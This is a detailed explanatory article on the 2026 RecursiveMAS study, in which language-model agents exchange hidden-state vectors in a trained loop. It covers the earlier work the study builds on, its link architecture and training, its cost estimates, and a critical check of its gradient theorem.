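# RecursiveMAS: the April 2026 study of AI agents that rework their reasoning in latent space

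## The study, its authors and the ideas it builds on

RecursiveMAS is a system in which several AI language models work together on one problem and exchange vectors, which are long lists of numbers from inside the models, instead of written messages. The models work in a loop, with each one passing its vectors to the next and the last passing its vectors back to the first. After a fixed number of rounds (one to three in the main experiments), the last model writes an answer in text. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026) proposed the design in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) dated 28 April 2026.

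They tested RecursiveMAS on nine benchmarks, standard sets of test questions in mathematics, science, medicine, programming and web search. They report that its accuracy was on average 8.3% higher (a relative gain, not percentage points) than that of the best competing method on each benchmark. Compared with a version of itself that sends text, it answered 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast and used 34.6% to 75.6% fewer tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

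Zou and colleagues give their institutions as the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Stanford University, the chip maker NVIDIA and MIT. The project page for *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* lists the same four, with twelve authors running from Xiyuan Yang and Jiaru Zou, who led the project, to James Zou. VentureBeat, a technology news site, credited Illinois and Stanford. Some reports have wrongly called it a Cornell University study, probably because the paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv. According to NISO (2026), a standards body for libraries and publishers, Cornell had hosted arXiv since 2001, and the server would become independent on 1 July 2026. Readers who opened the paper there in April therefore still saw Cornell's logo on the page. The link between the logo and the mistake is an inference consistent with these dates.

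Reports have called the rounds "micro-reflections", a word that isn't in the paper either. The paper's closest wording is that each agent can "iteratively reflect on earlier system outputs". Mechanically, this means a new round takes the previous round's vectors as part of its input.

### Tokens, hidden states and what a word leaves out

The way language models process text helps explain why anyone would want them to skip it. *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, a Quanta Magazine article reposted by the AI institute TRAILS, describes the process plainly. A model first splits its input into tokens and turns each one into an embedding, the vector that represents the token as it enters the model. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing in information from other positions in the text. The last layer's output at a given position is called the hidden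 state. The model uses the hidden state at the end of the text to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Researchers call the mathematical space that contains all these vectors latent space.

Around 2022 researchers noticed that models do much better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, describe accuracy on a maths problem rising from around 20% to over 80%. The gain depends on the model and the problems. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, on school maths. It got 16.5% of the problems right when trained to answer directly and 42.9%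 when trained to write out its steps.

Each of those steps requires the choice of a single token, though, and that choice loses information. In one of Hao and colleagues' test puzzles, the model has to find a path from a character called Alex to the right category through a network of statements in made-up words, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". Alex starts in four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one step of reasoning in vectors, the researchers made the model switch to words and read off the probabilities. Lempus was the most likely, at 0.33, but it was the wrong choice. A model that wrote out its reasoning and always took the most likely word would have written "lempus" at this point, with no record of the other two thirds of the probability. With only one step in vectors, the model ended up at an irrelevant category. When the researchers let it take a second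 step in vectors before writing anything, it gave a probability of 0.87 to rorpus, which lies beyond grimpus, and went on to solve the puzzle. A GPT-2 trained to write out all of its steps reached a dead end on the same puzzle and made up a rule to get out of it.

This is a single puzzle that the researchers chose, but they found the same pattern across the test set. The model typically spread its probability over several candidates after the first step and narrowed them down after the second.

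The loss is also only partial within a single model. After a model writes "lempus", its later computations can still use intermediate vectors from earlier positions, so some of what it had computed about grimpus may survive. When two models exchange text, only the words pass between them. The argument against text therefore applies more naturally to communication between models than to reasoning within one.

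In this line of research, an agent is a language model with a role, and a multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on the same problem and pass their results along. In the arrangement that Zou and colleagues test most, a planner proposes steps, a critic improves the plan and a solver works out the answer. In an ordinary system of this kind, the planner writes its plan token by token. The critic has to wait for the plan before reading it and writing its own version, and the solver has to wait for both. If the group goes over the problem three times, it has to do all of this writing three times.

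### Earlier work

RecursiveMAS joins three ideas, each of which other researchers had already tried on its own.

Hao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, supplied the idea of feeding a model its own hidden states, in a method they called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model turns its hidden state into a token and then turns the token back into an embedding, but Coconut skips both conversions and uses the hidden state directly as the next input. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, h(t+1) = f([E; h(t)]), where f is the model, E stands for the embeddings so far and h(t) is the latest hidden state. The resulting sequence of hidden states is a latent thought. To train a model to do this, Hao and colleagues began with written chains of thought and replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time, starting from the first. Without this gradual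 schedule, accuracy on school maths fell to 14.4%, no better than answering directly.

The results were mixed. On the network puzzles, Coconut scored 97.0% using 14 tokens per problem, while written reasoning scored 77.5% using 49. On school maths, Coconut scored 34.1%, below the 42.9% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues also trained a version on the same gradual schedule but with a meaningless filler token in place of each vector, and it scored 96.6% on the puzzles. Most of the gain on the puzzles therefore seems to have come from the training schedule, and very little from what the vectors held. School maths is better evidence for the vectors, since the filler version scored only 24.1% there, ten points below Coconut. Much of this work used very small models, but by February 2026 *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had reproduced Coconut on a model with 4 billion parameters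 (the numbers a model learns in training), about the size of the larger agents in RecursiveMAS.

A second way to get more computation out of a model without more text is to run its layers more than once. The idea is older than Coconut, and the online primer *Recursive Transformers* traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2018. A team that included Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland tested it on a large scale in 2025, with a model of 3.5 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. According to TRAILS's article, the model has eight layers. Two prepare the input, two turn the result into a token, and the four in between can repeat as often as needed, so 25 passes through the middle amount to a model of 104 layers. The model stops looping once its vectors no longer change much, and it took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school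 maths. On elementary maths it scored about 28%, against 4% for OLMo-7B, which has twice as many parameters. In October 2025, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues introduced LoopLM, which builds looping into a language model from its initial training on, with a family of models named Ouro. Zou and colleagues compare RecursiveMAS with one of the Ouro models in their experiments.

Looping and Coconut both keep the model working in latent space, but Coconut makes the sequence longer by adding each hidden state to the end of the input as a new position. A looped model keeps the sequence the same length and processes all of it again on each pass. Zou and colleagues write this as H(r) = f(H(r−1)), where H(0) is the input embeddings and r is the number of the pass. They call such models "recursive language models", a name other researchers use for a program around an ordinary model that lets it call models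 on selected parts of a long document. Looping is now used outside research, if a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) is right that OpenAI's Astra uses it under the name "recurrent depth".

The third idea is for agents to share their internal states. Pham and colleagues tried this in 2023 with models that debated through embeddings. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, a team from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, Carnegie Mellon and Meta presented another such system. According to MBZUAI's *Mind meld*, the system's agents reached agreement faster and solved problems more accurately than agents that exchanged text. The closest predecessor of RecursiveMAS is LatentMAS. Zou, Yang and colleagues described it in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, which they made public in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning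 conference ICML in 2026. Seven of that paper's thirteen authors also worked on RecursiveMAS. In LatentMAS, each agent produces latent thoughts from its own hidden states, much as Coconut does, and the agents share what they have computed without turning it into text. The system needs no training, so setting it up takes little compute, but no part of it learns from whether the group got the answer right. Other groups have since tested how much information its messages actually convey.

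### What was new in April 2026

RecursiveMAS takes something from each of these. Each agent produces latent thoughts, as in Coconut, and passes them to other agents as vectors, as in LatentMAS. The loop comes from the looped models. Zou and colleagues treat each agent, a whole language model, as if it were one layer of a much larger model, and a round as one pass through all the agents.

Zou and colleagues added training across the connections between agents. In the larger of their two planner-critic-solver systems, the planner is a Gemma model from Google, the critic a Llama model from Meta and the solver a Qwen model from Alibaba. Each model learned its own latent space, so a vector that Gemma can use may be meaningless to Llama, and may not have the right number of entries. Text avoids this problem because all three models can read it. To do without text, the researchers put a small trained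 network, the RecursiveLink, at each connection to translate the vectors, and leave the language models unchanged. They train the links between agents together, through all the rounds, based on whether the final answer is right.

They describe this as the first attempt to extend looping from a single model to a system of agents. The claim seems fair if it refers only to a trained loop in latent space that runs through different models. Earlier systems already had agents that went over a problem several times in text, and others had agents that exchanged vectors.

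Their formal definition describes "recursive multi-agent evolution" as a series of system states, S(0), S(1) and so on up to S(n), in which every agent adjusts its vectors in light of the others' and the updated system is "better aligned for the given problem". Improvement is therefore part of the definition, but the design does not guarantee it. A loop can also carry an early error into the next round, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

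## How the agents pass hidden states around a loop

Zou and colleagues built their planner-critic-solver system in two sizes. The smaller, Light, uses models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The larger, Scaled, uses Gemma3-4B as planner, Llama3.2-3B as critic and Qwen3.5-4B as solver. Scaled shows the design better because its links have to translate between models from three companies.

One of the questions printed in the study will serve as an example of how the loop works. A 45-year-old mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is pale and sweating, his pupils are contracted, and a doctor hears wheezing throughout his lungs. The question lists four treatments and asks which is best.

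### Three rounds on one question

The planner's prompt is ordinary text with a slot for vectors. It begins with a statement that the model is a planner agent, followed by the phrase "the latent information from previous round" and the slot. Then come an instruction to write a step-by-step plan for solving the question and, last, the question itself. The slot is empty in the first round, so the planner works from the question alone. Seddik and Fard (2026) note in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, a later paper that builds on RecursiveMAS, that this is the only turn in which an agent does so.

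Normally Gemma would use the hidden state at the end of the prompt to choose the first word of the plan. In RecursiveMAS, a RecursiveLink inside the agent instead converts that hidden state into a vector that can serve as input, and Gemma runs again with that vector added to the end of its input. This is one latent step. After m steps, the planner has a sequence of hidden states but has not yet written any text. Zou and colleagues tried values of m from 0 to 128. The code they had released by early May 2026 sets m to 32 by default, with 48 recommended for some benchmarks.

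Another link then converts Gemma's states into vectors for Llama. These go into the slot in the critic's prompt, which asks for a critique of the initial plan and an improved version. Every agent, including the critic, also gets the full text of the mechanic's case in every round, so the links only have to carry what the previous agent worked out about it. A language model of this kind processes its input from left to right, and the case comes after the slot, so the critic can draw on the planner's vectors as it processes the case.

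The critic takes m latent steps and passes its states to the solver, which also takes m latent steps. In the first round the solver doesn't write anything. A third link converts its states into vectors for Gemma, and these fill the planner's slot at the start of the second round.

The second round uses the same prompts with new vectors. Each slot holds only the vectors from the previous agent, so in round two Gemma gets Qwen's vectors and nothing directly from its own first turn. If the planner had a good idea in round one but it is missing from the critic's vectors, the planner has to come up with it again.

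In the third round, the planner and critic take their latent steps as before. The solver then receives the critic's vectors and writes its answer in text. The three rounds take nine turns in total, and in each of the first eight, one agent passes vectors to the next without writing any text.

In the released code, the solver's latent steps only supply the planner with vectors for another round. The solver writes from its prompt and the critic's vectors. A system that runs for a single round therefore gains nothing from the solver's latent steps, and information moves only from planner to solver.

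In its last turn on the mechanic's case, the solver writes a fairly long, ordinary chain of thought. It goes through the symptoms, concludes that he has organophosphate poisoning (a danger of some pesticides), considers each of the four options and correctly picks atropine and pralidoxime. Zou and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 tokens for this turn on medical questions and up to 16,000 on competition mathematics. The loop replaces the messages between agents, but much of the reasoning may still happen in text at the end. The text alone doesn't show which parts of the diagnosis came from the vectors and which Qwen would have reached without them.

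### What the links do to a vector

The hidden state needs converting because the models are frozen, meaning that training never changes them. Hao and colleagues could feed hidden states straight back into GPT-2 because they retrained the whole model to accept them. The first layer of an off-the-shelf model has only ever received token embeddings, while its last layer has learned to produce vectors for predicting the next token. Nothing in the model's original training required the two kinds of vector to have similar directions or sizes, so the link has to adapt the hidden state before the first layer receives it.

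For the link inside an agent, the inner link, Zou and colleagues give this formula:

R_in(h) = h + W2 σ(W1 h)

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 2,560 numbers for Gemma3-4B, and W1 and W2 are matrices whose entries the link learns. Multiplying h by W1 gives a new list in which each number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in h. σ is GELU, a function applied to each number separately, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Without it, W1 and W2 would amount to a single matrix, and the link could learn only weighted sums. Multiplying by W2 then gives a list of the original length, which the link adds to h.

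That last addition is a residual connection, so the matrices need to learn only a correction to h. If W2 were all zeros, the link would return h exactly. Zou and colleagues argue that this preserves most of what the hidden state holds and leaves the link to learn only the difference between hidden states and embeddings. In their tests, links with the residual connection did better than those without it.

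For vectors of 2,560 numbers, W1 and W2 together have about 13.1 million entries. Zou and colleagues report almost exactly that many trained parameters for their system, so their figure almost certainly excludes the links between agents.

For those links, the outer links, the formula has one more matrix:

R_out(h) = W3 h + W2 σ(W1 h)

The critic, Llama3.2-3B, works with vectors of 3,072 numbers, while Gemma's have 2,560. Vectors of different lengths can't be added, so h can't be used unchanged as it is in the inner link. W3, a matrix with 3,072 rows and 2,560 columns, converts h to Llama's length. W2 also produces a vector of 3,072 numbers, so the sum has the right length for the critic.

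W3 would be needed even between models of the same width, because each model has its own latent space. For the same reason, the argument for the residual connection is weaker for outer links. Nothing passes through them unchanged, and W3 has to learn the basic translation from examples.

The released code departs from the paper's formulas in several ways. Both kinds of link normalise vectors on the way in and on the way out, shifting and rescaling the numbers in each vector to a standard average and spread. The inner link therefore computes LN(h + W2 σ(W1 LN(h))), where LN is the normalisation, and the size of its output no longer depends on the size of h. In the outer link, the intermediate vector between W1 and W2 is twice as long as the receiving model's vectors. The paper also describes a handover in which the sender's hidden states go directly into the outer link, whereas the code passes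 them through the sender's inner link first, the same order that Seddik and Fard describe.

Each model has its own inner link, and three outer links connect the models in a loop. In RecursiveMAS's *Sequential-Light-Outerlinks*, the files that the group published for the smaller system, these links run from planner to critic, from critic to solver and from solver back to planner. Every round uses the same three, so a third round takes more computing but adds no parameters. The links need direct access to each model's hidden states and input layer, so the design works only with models that users can run themselves, not those that a company offers only through a text interface.

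### Two stages of training

Zou and colleagues train the inner links first, each agent separately. They take a question x and a target text y that the agent ought to produce, look up the embeddings of the target text in the agent's own input layer, and train the link to minimise

L_in = 1 − cos(R_in(H), Emb(y))

H stands for the agent's hidden states, Emb(y) for the embeddings of the target text, and cos for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The loss is therefore zero when each converted hidden state points in exactly the same direction as the embedding it should match.

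In use, the link's output replaces the next token's embedding, so this training teaches a latent step to imitate writing a token and reading it back in, without choosing a token in between. The vector can still hold more than one candidate, which was the case for using vectors, because the loss doesn't force the link to commit to one. When several next tokens are plausible, the vector with the lowest expected loss points along the average of their directions, weighted by how likely each one is. A well-trained link would therefore produce a blend of candidates, much like the mixture of categories that Hao and colleagues found after one step on the puzzle about Alex. The trained links may fall short of this blend, since each computes its output from only the hidden state and two matrices.

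The outer links come second, and Zou and colleagues train them all together. They run the whole system for n rounds on a question and compare the solver's text with the reference answer:

L_out = CE(S(n)(S(n−1)(… S(1)(x))), y)

S(1) is the system in its first round. Its result goes into S(2), and so on to the last round. CE is cross-entropy, which is higher when the solver gives the reference answer a lower probability. Each token of the reference answer adds the negative natural logarithm of its probability to the loss, so a token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 and one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69.

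Training then works backwards from this number. It calculates how a small change in each entry of the last outer link would have altered the loss, then does the same for the link before it, and continues through Qwen, Llama and Gemma to the first round. The models' own parameters don't change, but the calculation passes through them, so the computer must keep the intermediate results of every turn until the calculation is finished. Since each outer link is used in several rounds, training adds up its effects across those rounds to make a single adjustment.

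This procedure works because the messages are vectors. If the agents passed tokens instead, training would have no gradient to follow, because token choice is discrete and a tiny change in a link would usually leave the choice the same. Zou and colleagues also give a theorem about how well the links preserve the training signal as it passes back through them.

The loss rewards giving high probability to the wording of a reference solution, which is the usual way to fine-tune language models. A solution that reaches the right treatment by another route would therefore score worse than one that follows the reference. This stage also has no separate loss for the planner's or the critic's vectors. Seddik and Fard object that when the solver can already answer a question without help, the loss is low whatever the other two agents send, so the links learn little from that question.

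The descriptions differ slightly on which links the second stage trains. According to a caption on the project page, it optimises all of them. The paper's text and the training instructions in the code repository, RecursiveMAS (2026), mention training only the outer links, with the inner links loaded as trained in the first stage.

### Where the target texts came from

Zou and colleagues took the questions and answers from four existing collections: s1K for mathematics, m1k for medicine and science, OpenCodeReasoning for programming, and ARPO-SFT for problems that require a search engine or a Python interpreter. The first training stage requires a target text for every role, but these collections have answers and no plans or critiques. For the planner-critic-solver systems, a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, rewrote each answer into an initial step-by-step plan and an improved plan.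 The initial plan became the planner's target, the improved plan became the critic's, and the original answer was the solver's.

This model has 397 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest agent in the Scaled system. RecursiveMAS uses it only to prepare the data, not to answer questions. But the planner and critic learned from targets that a far more capable model wrote with access to the answer.

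The training runs used batches of four examples and texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They also seem to have produced a separate set of links for each kind of task. The repository has separate data sets for mathematics and code, and its example commands train both kinds of link on one data set at a time. According to Seddik and Fard, who used the mathematics set in their own experiments, it contains material from both s1K and m1k, so it includes the medical questions too. The group published ready-made links on the day of the paper and the complete training code and data on 28 June 2026. It warns in the repository that the ready-made links are for exploration and can't replace the task-specific training behind the paper's results. The accuracy figures for the Scaled system on algebra and on programming therefore probably describe the same three models with different links between them.

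### Training with a plan to read, running without one

According to Seddik and Fard, the system gets its hidden states differently during training than when it answers questions. In training, the planner processes its prompt followed by the finished target plan in one pass, and the hidden states at the plan's positions become the message to the critic. When the system answers questions, the planner has only its prompt and must produce each vector from the ones before.

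If the target plan for the mechanic's case begins by checking for organophosphate poisoning, those words are part of Gemma's input during training. Gemma's hidden states can then pass the diagnosis to Llama even if Gemma couldn't have made it, and the outer links learn to translate messages that contain it. For a new patient, the message contains only what Gemma, a model with 4 billion parameters, worked out in a few dozen steps.

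Zou and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and some of their wording suggests that there isn't one. For instance, they call the states in the first loss latent thoughts that the agent has generated. But that loss compares hidden states with the embeddings of a whole target text, which makes sense only if there is a state for each token. A pass over the text produces those states, while 32 steps of free generation would not. The paper's formula therefore supports Seddik and Fard on the first stage.

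The evidence for the second stage is weaker. In the repository, both stages use the same data, which includes separate texts for each role. This is consistent with every agent processing its target text, but also with the system using only the questions and final answers. The account of the second stage therefore relies mostly on Seddik and Fard, though they built their experiments on this system and its data.

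Training this way is practical because a model can process a known text at all positions at once, whereas it has to generate latent steps one after another. Developers train ordinary language models on known text for the same reason, and those models also have to continue from their own output when in use. But when a model writes a token, small errors in the hidden state usually disappear, because a slightly wrong vector still leads to the same word. RecursiveMAS lacks this safeguard in its latent steps, which pass the slightly wrong vector on. With 32 steps per turn and eight turns without text, a three-round answer involves 256 of these steps, and an error in an early one can affect all the later ones.

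The difference can't have inflated the benchmark scores, because the system had to generate its own states during those tests. It may well have lowered the scores, because the outer links were trained on better messages than they get in use.

The first stage teaches each latent step to stand in for roughly one token, but plans are longer than 32 tokens. Zou and colleagues print a seven-step plan of more than a hundred words, which the text version of the system wrote for a maths problem. Its first 32 tokens would hardly get past step one. Either the vectors come to hold much more than a token each, which the first stage doesn't train them to do, or the critic receives only the opening of a plan. The second stage could only partly help, because it can change how the outer links translate the planner's states but not how the planner produces them.

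### Three other arrangements

Zou and colleagues also tried the links with agents that divide the work differently. Like those in Light and Scaled, these agents use models that anyone can download.

| Arrangement | Role | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Maths specialist | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Mixture | Code specialist | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
| Mixture | Science specialist | BioMistral-7B |
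| Mixture | Summarizer | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Distillation | Expert | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Distillation | Learner | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Deliberation | Reflector | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Deliberation | Tool-caller | Qwen3.5-4B with Python and web search |

In the mixture, the three specialists work on the same question in parallel, whatever its subject. The summarizer's prompt has a slot for each of them. The summarizer sends its vectors back to all three in every round except the last, when it writes the answer. RecursiveMAS's *Mixture-Outerlinks* has six outer links, one in each direction between the summarizer and each specialist. The specialists never exchange anything directly, so information from the science model reaches the maths model only through the summarizer.

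In the distillation arrangement, a larger expert model sends guidance as vectors to a smaller learner, which turns it into an answer. RecursiveMAS's *Distillation-Outerlinks* also contains a link from the learner back to the expert for further rounds. This arrangement can save the computation the larger model would need to write text. The name is confusing because distillation normally means training a small model on a large one's output and then using the small one alone. Here the learner's parameters never change, and the expert has to run every time.

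In the deliberation arrangement, a reflector tries to improve the current solution and a tool-caller can run Python code or search the web. RecursiveMAS's *Deliberation-Outerlinks* again has one link in each direction. Both agents are versions of the same model, which should make translating between them easier than translating from Gemma to Llama. Zou and colleagues write that the two go back and forth until they reach a consensus, but the method they describe elsewhere runs for a fixed number of rounds, and they don't describe any test for agreement.

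The target texts also differ between agents. The planner's and the critic's inner links train on text written by a larger model. The specialists and the expert each write responses to the training questions, and each model's link then trains on its own responses. For the summarizer, the learner and both agents in the deliberation arrangement, the target texts are the reference answers.

Tools are awkward to use in a loop without text, because a search query has to be in words. In Zou and colleagues' example, the system is asked who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. It goes through two rounds in latent space, with no search results, before it writes anything. In the third round it searches for the founding year, finds 1812, searches again for the president and answers James Madison.

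## The theoretical case for skipping text

Zou and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for exchanging vectors instead of words. The first, Proposition 3.1, is that passing vectors reduces running time because agents don't have to choose every word from a large vocabulary. The second, Theorem 4.1, is that during training, a correction nearly disappears when it travels backwards through a word but survives when it travels through a RecursiveLink. Both arguments start from something true but prove less than the paper concludes from them.

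### The cost of choosing a word

The proposition counts arithmetic operations for N agents. Each agent has a context of up to t tokens and generates m more tokens or latent steps. The width d is the number of entries in each of the model's vectors, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The full expressions, from the paper's appendix, are:

Text: Θ(N(m|V|d + (t+m)d² + (t+m)²d))

Vectors: Θ(N(md² + (t+m)d² + (t+m)²d))

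Θ means that the running time grows in proportion to the expression, ignoring constant factors. Both systems share the last two terms, (t+m)d² for passing every position through the model's layers and (t+m)²d for attention, in which each position draws on the others. The first terms differ. To choose a token, a model calculates a score for every entry in its vocabulary, using d multiplications for each, so m tokens take m|V|d. A link multiplies by matrices with about d² entries, so m latent steps take md².

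The main text of the July 2026 revision omits the shared term (t+m)d² from the expression for vectors. This is presumably a slip, since the term was in the April version and is still in the appendix. A reader of the main text could conclude that RecursiveMAS avoids work that both systems have to do. The missing term is larger than the attention term when the context and the generated steps together number fewer than d.

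Even the full expression omits the computation needed to generate the final answer. The solver writes its last turn in text and scores the whole vocabulary for every token, so an end-to-end count for RecursiveMAS must add m|V|d.

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which is about the size of the agents in the Scaled system, gives a rough idea of the saving the proposition describes. It has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and a width of 2,560, so the matrix that scores the vocabulary has about 0.39 billion weights. An inner link of that width has 13.1 million, so it needs about a thirtieth of the computation. Zou and colleagues are referring to this saving when they describe the vocabulary step as computationally demanding.

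But the model's layers contain another 3.6 billion weights, and every token and every latent step passes through all of them. Writing a token uses about 4.0 billion weights, and taking a latent step uses about 3.6 billion. A latent step therefore takes a little over 9% less computation, which would make it about 1.1 times as fast. Attention adds the same amount of computation to both, which brings that ratio closer to 1. A larger vocabulary would raise it somewhat.

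The Θ notation omits constant factors, which hides how much computation the model's layers take. For a width of 2,560, d² is about 6.6 million, so the expressions appear to give 0.39 billion operations for choosing a word and 6.6 million for the rest of the model. The layers actually take about 550 times d², because there are dozens of them with several matrices in each. Omitting that factor is legitimate in a statement about growth, but it makes the proposition a poor guide to any particular model's speed.

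### Why the number of steps matters more

Both expressions use the same m, as if an agent needed one latent step for each token it would otherwise have written. In practice the latent system takes far fewer steps.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the text version of the Scaled system used 1,471 tokens per problem with one round, 2,794 with two and 4,100 with three. Each extra round added about 1,300 tokens across the three agents. In RecursiveMAS, an extra round adds 3m latent steps, which is 96 at the released default of m = 32, or 240 at m = 80, where Zou and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off.

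If m is 80, a three-round answer takes 640 latent steps in the eight turns without text, plus an average of 893 tokens for the answer itself. The total is 1,533 steps against 4,100 tokens, a ratio of 2.7, and Zou and colleagues measured a speedup of 2.6 on this benchmark. The match is partly luck, since the same count gives 4.0 on the 2025 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, where the measured speedup was 2.1. Still, a per-step saving of a tenth can't produce either measured speedup, or the speedup of 1.8 on MATH500 in *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026), a later paper that reran both systems for three rounds.

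The number of steps also explains why the advantage grows with the number of rounds. Each extra round adds hundreds of tokens per agent in the text system but only a few dozen latent steps per agent in RecursiveMAS. If m were equal in both systems, the ratio could not rise much above 1.1, however many rounds they ran.

The case for speed depends on the proposition's assumption that a few dozen vectors can do the job of several hundred words. Seddik and Fard give a formula for how much less likely the correct answer becomes if they can't. If replacing the sender's text with vectors raises the receiving agent's loss by Λ on each token of the correct answer, the probability of the whole answer, n tokens long, falls by a factor of e^(nΛ). An increase of only 0.01 per token adds up to make a 500-token answer about 150 times less likely. Accuracy needn't fall nearly as much, because a solver can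 often reach the right result in other words.

### What a word does to the training signal

The backward calculation that trains the outer links produces a gradient, which measures how each earlier number affected the loss. At each handover between agents, the calculation multiplies the gradient by a Jacobian, a matrix of how much each outgoing number changes when each incoming number changes slightly. The norm of a Jacobian J, written ‖J‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change. If the norm is far below 1 at every handover, almost none of the gradient reaches the planner's first turn.

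A real choice of token has no useful gradient, so Zou and colleagues analyse a smoother substitute:

R_text(h) = W_in softmax(W_out h)

The matrix W_out turns the hidden state into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. W_in then produces the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Zou and colleagues assume that the norms of both matrices stay below some constant. The Jacobian is then W_in S W_out, where

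S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ contains the product of every pair of probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Each entry of S is then 0.0099 or −0.0099. If training lowers the second word's score by 0.1 and raises the first word's by 0.1, the first word's probability rises by about 0.002. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the same change would raise it by 0.05, or 25 times as much. When a model is almost certain of a word, small changes in its hidden state hardly affect the output.

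In the general case, S has no negative eigenvalues, so its norm can't exceed the sum of its diagonal entries p(1−p), which is 1 − Σp². In the example this sum is 0.0198. Entropy, −Σp ln p, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Since −ln p is at least 1−p for any probability, the entropy is at least as large as that sum. In the example it is 0.056. So if the entropy is at most ε, the norm of S is also at most ε, and the norm of the whole Jacobian is at most a constant times ε.

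This half of the theorem is correct, and the effect compounds with each handover. A three-round answer has eight handovers, so if each one multiplied the gradient by 0.0198, about 2 parts in 100 trillion would be left.

The result depends on the model being confident. Many words in a text are nearly certain, but those where an argument could go several ways are not. In the puzzle about Alex, the most likely category had a probability of 0.33. The norm of S is then at least 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.22, which is eleven times the figure in the two-word example. The gradient through text is therefore weakest where the model is nearly certain of the next word, and much stronger where it has a real choice.

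Zou and colleagues call their averaged embedding "text-based SFT", but it differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example texts. In ordinary fine-tuning, each agent has its own target text, and the correction starts at that agent's output without having to pass back through another agent's words. The theorem is a good reason not to train a whole text loop by sending gradients through it, but it doesn't show that agents which exchange text are hard to train.

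*Learning to Communicate* (2026) introduces DiffMAS, a system whose agents share internal states and train together through the whole chain, and compares it with agents that exchange text and were fine-tuned on the same data. The two systems tied at 76.7% on the 2024 AIME. DiffMAS led by 56.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, a difference of two problems, and by 60.1% to 53.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The text agents clearly learned something, and training together through internal states probably helped a little more. The two systems also send different kinds of messages, so joint training may not account for the whole gap.

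### What a link does to it

For the link, Zou and colleagues obtain the Jacobian

J = I + W2 Σ′ W1

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Σ′ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the GELU function. The I comes from the residual connection. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1−δ,

‖J‖ ≥ Ω(1 − √((1/d) ln(1/δ)))

Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". With a width of 2,560 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.04, so the bound is close to 1.

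The last step of the printed proof fails in both the April and July versions. Zou and colleagues correctly note that ‖J‖ differs from 1 by at most the norm of W2Σ′W1, then state that this norm is at most O(√((1/d) ln(1/δ)) + 1). Subtracting a quantity of order 1 from 1 can leave zero or less, and a norm is never negative, so this step gives no useful lower bound on ‖J‖. Deleting the "+1" wouldn't help, because the product of two random matrices of this kind has a norm of order 1.

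A different argument gives the bound they wanted. The theorem assumes Kaiming initialisation, which draws each entry of W1 and W2 at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/d. Pick any vector v of length 1 before drawing them. The largest stretch can't be smaller than the number vᵀJv, which measures how much of v is still there after the link, and

vᵀJv = 1 + vᵀW2Σ′W1v

For any given W1, the second term is a weighted sum of the entries of W2. These entries are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms mostly cancel out. The sum has a standard deviation of at most about 2.3/√d, or 0.045 for a width of 2,560. vᵀJv therefore very likely lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and ‖J‖ is at least as large as vᵀJv. The theorem's inequality is true under its assumptions, although the paper's proof doesn't establish it.

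Zou and colleagues write that gradients stay "near constant" with a norm close to 1, but the inequality only rules out a norm well below 1. Under the same assumptions, the vector W2Σ′W1v is nearly at right angles to v and at least about as long, so a link typically stretches a small change by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8. Over eight links, that could multiply a gradient by 15 or more, so the danger at the start of training, if there is one, is that gradients grow too large.

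The same calculation suggests that avoiding the softmax, rather than adding the residual connection, keeps gradients from vanishing. Without the I, a link would still pass on a change at roughly its original size. This fits the accuracy tests, in which two-layer links could still be trained without the residual connection, scoring 85.6% on MATH500 compared with 88.0% with it.

### From one link to the whole loop

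All of this concerns a single link before training. Training changes W1 and W2, and the theorem has no condition that would keep the bound true afterwards. The theorem also covers only the case W3 = I, in which an outer link has the same formula as an inner one. W3 can't be I between the planner and the critic of the Scaled system, because their vectors differ in length. Yet the outer links are the ones Zou and colleagues train through all the rounds. The released links also normalise their output, a step the theorem's formula omits. If a vector's numbers have a spread of 5, normalising divides them by 5 and shrinks any small change in them by about as much, unless the link learns to scale it back up.

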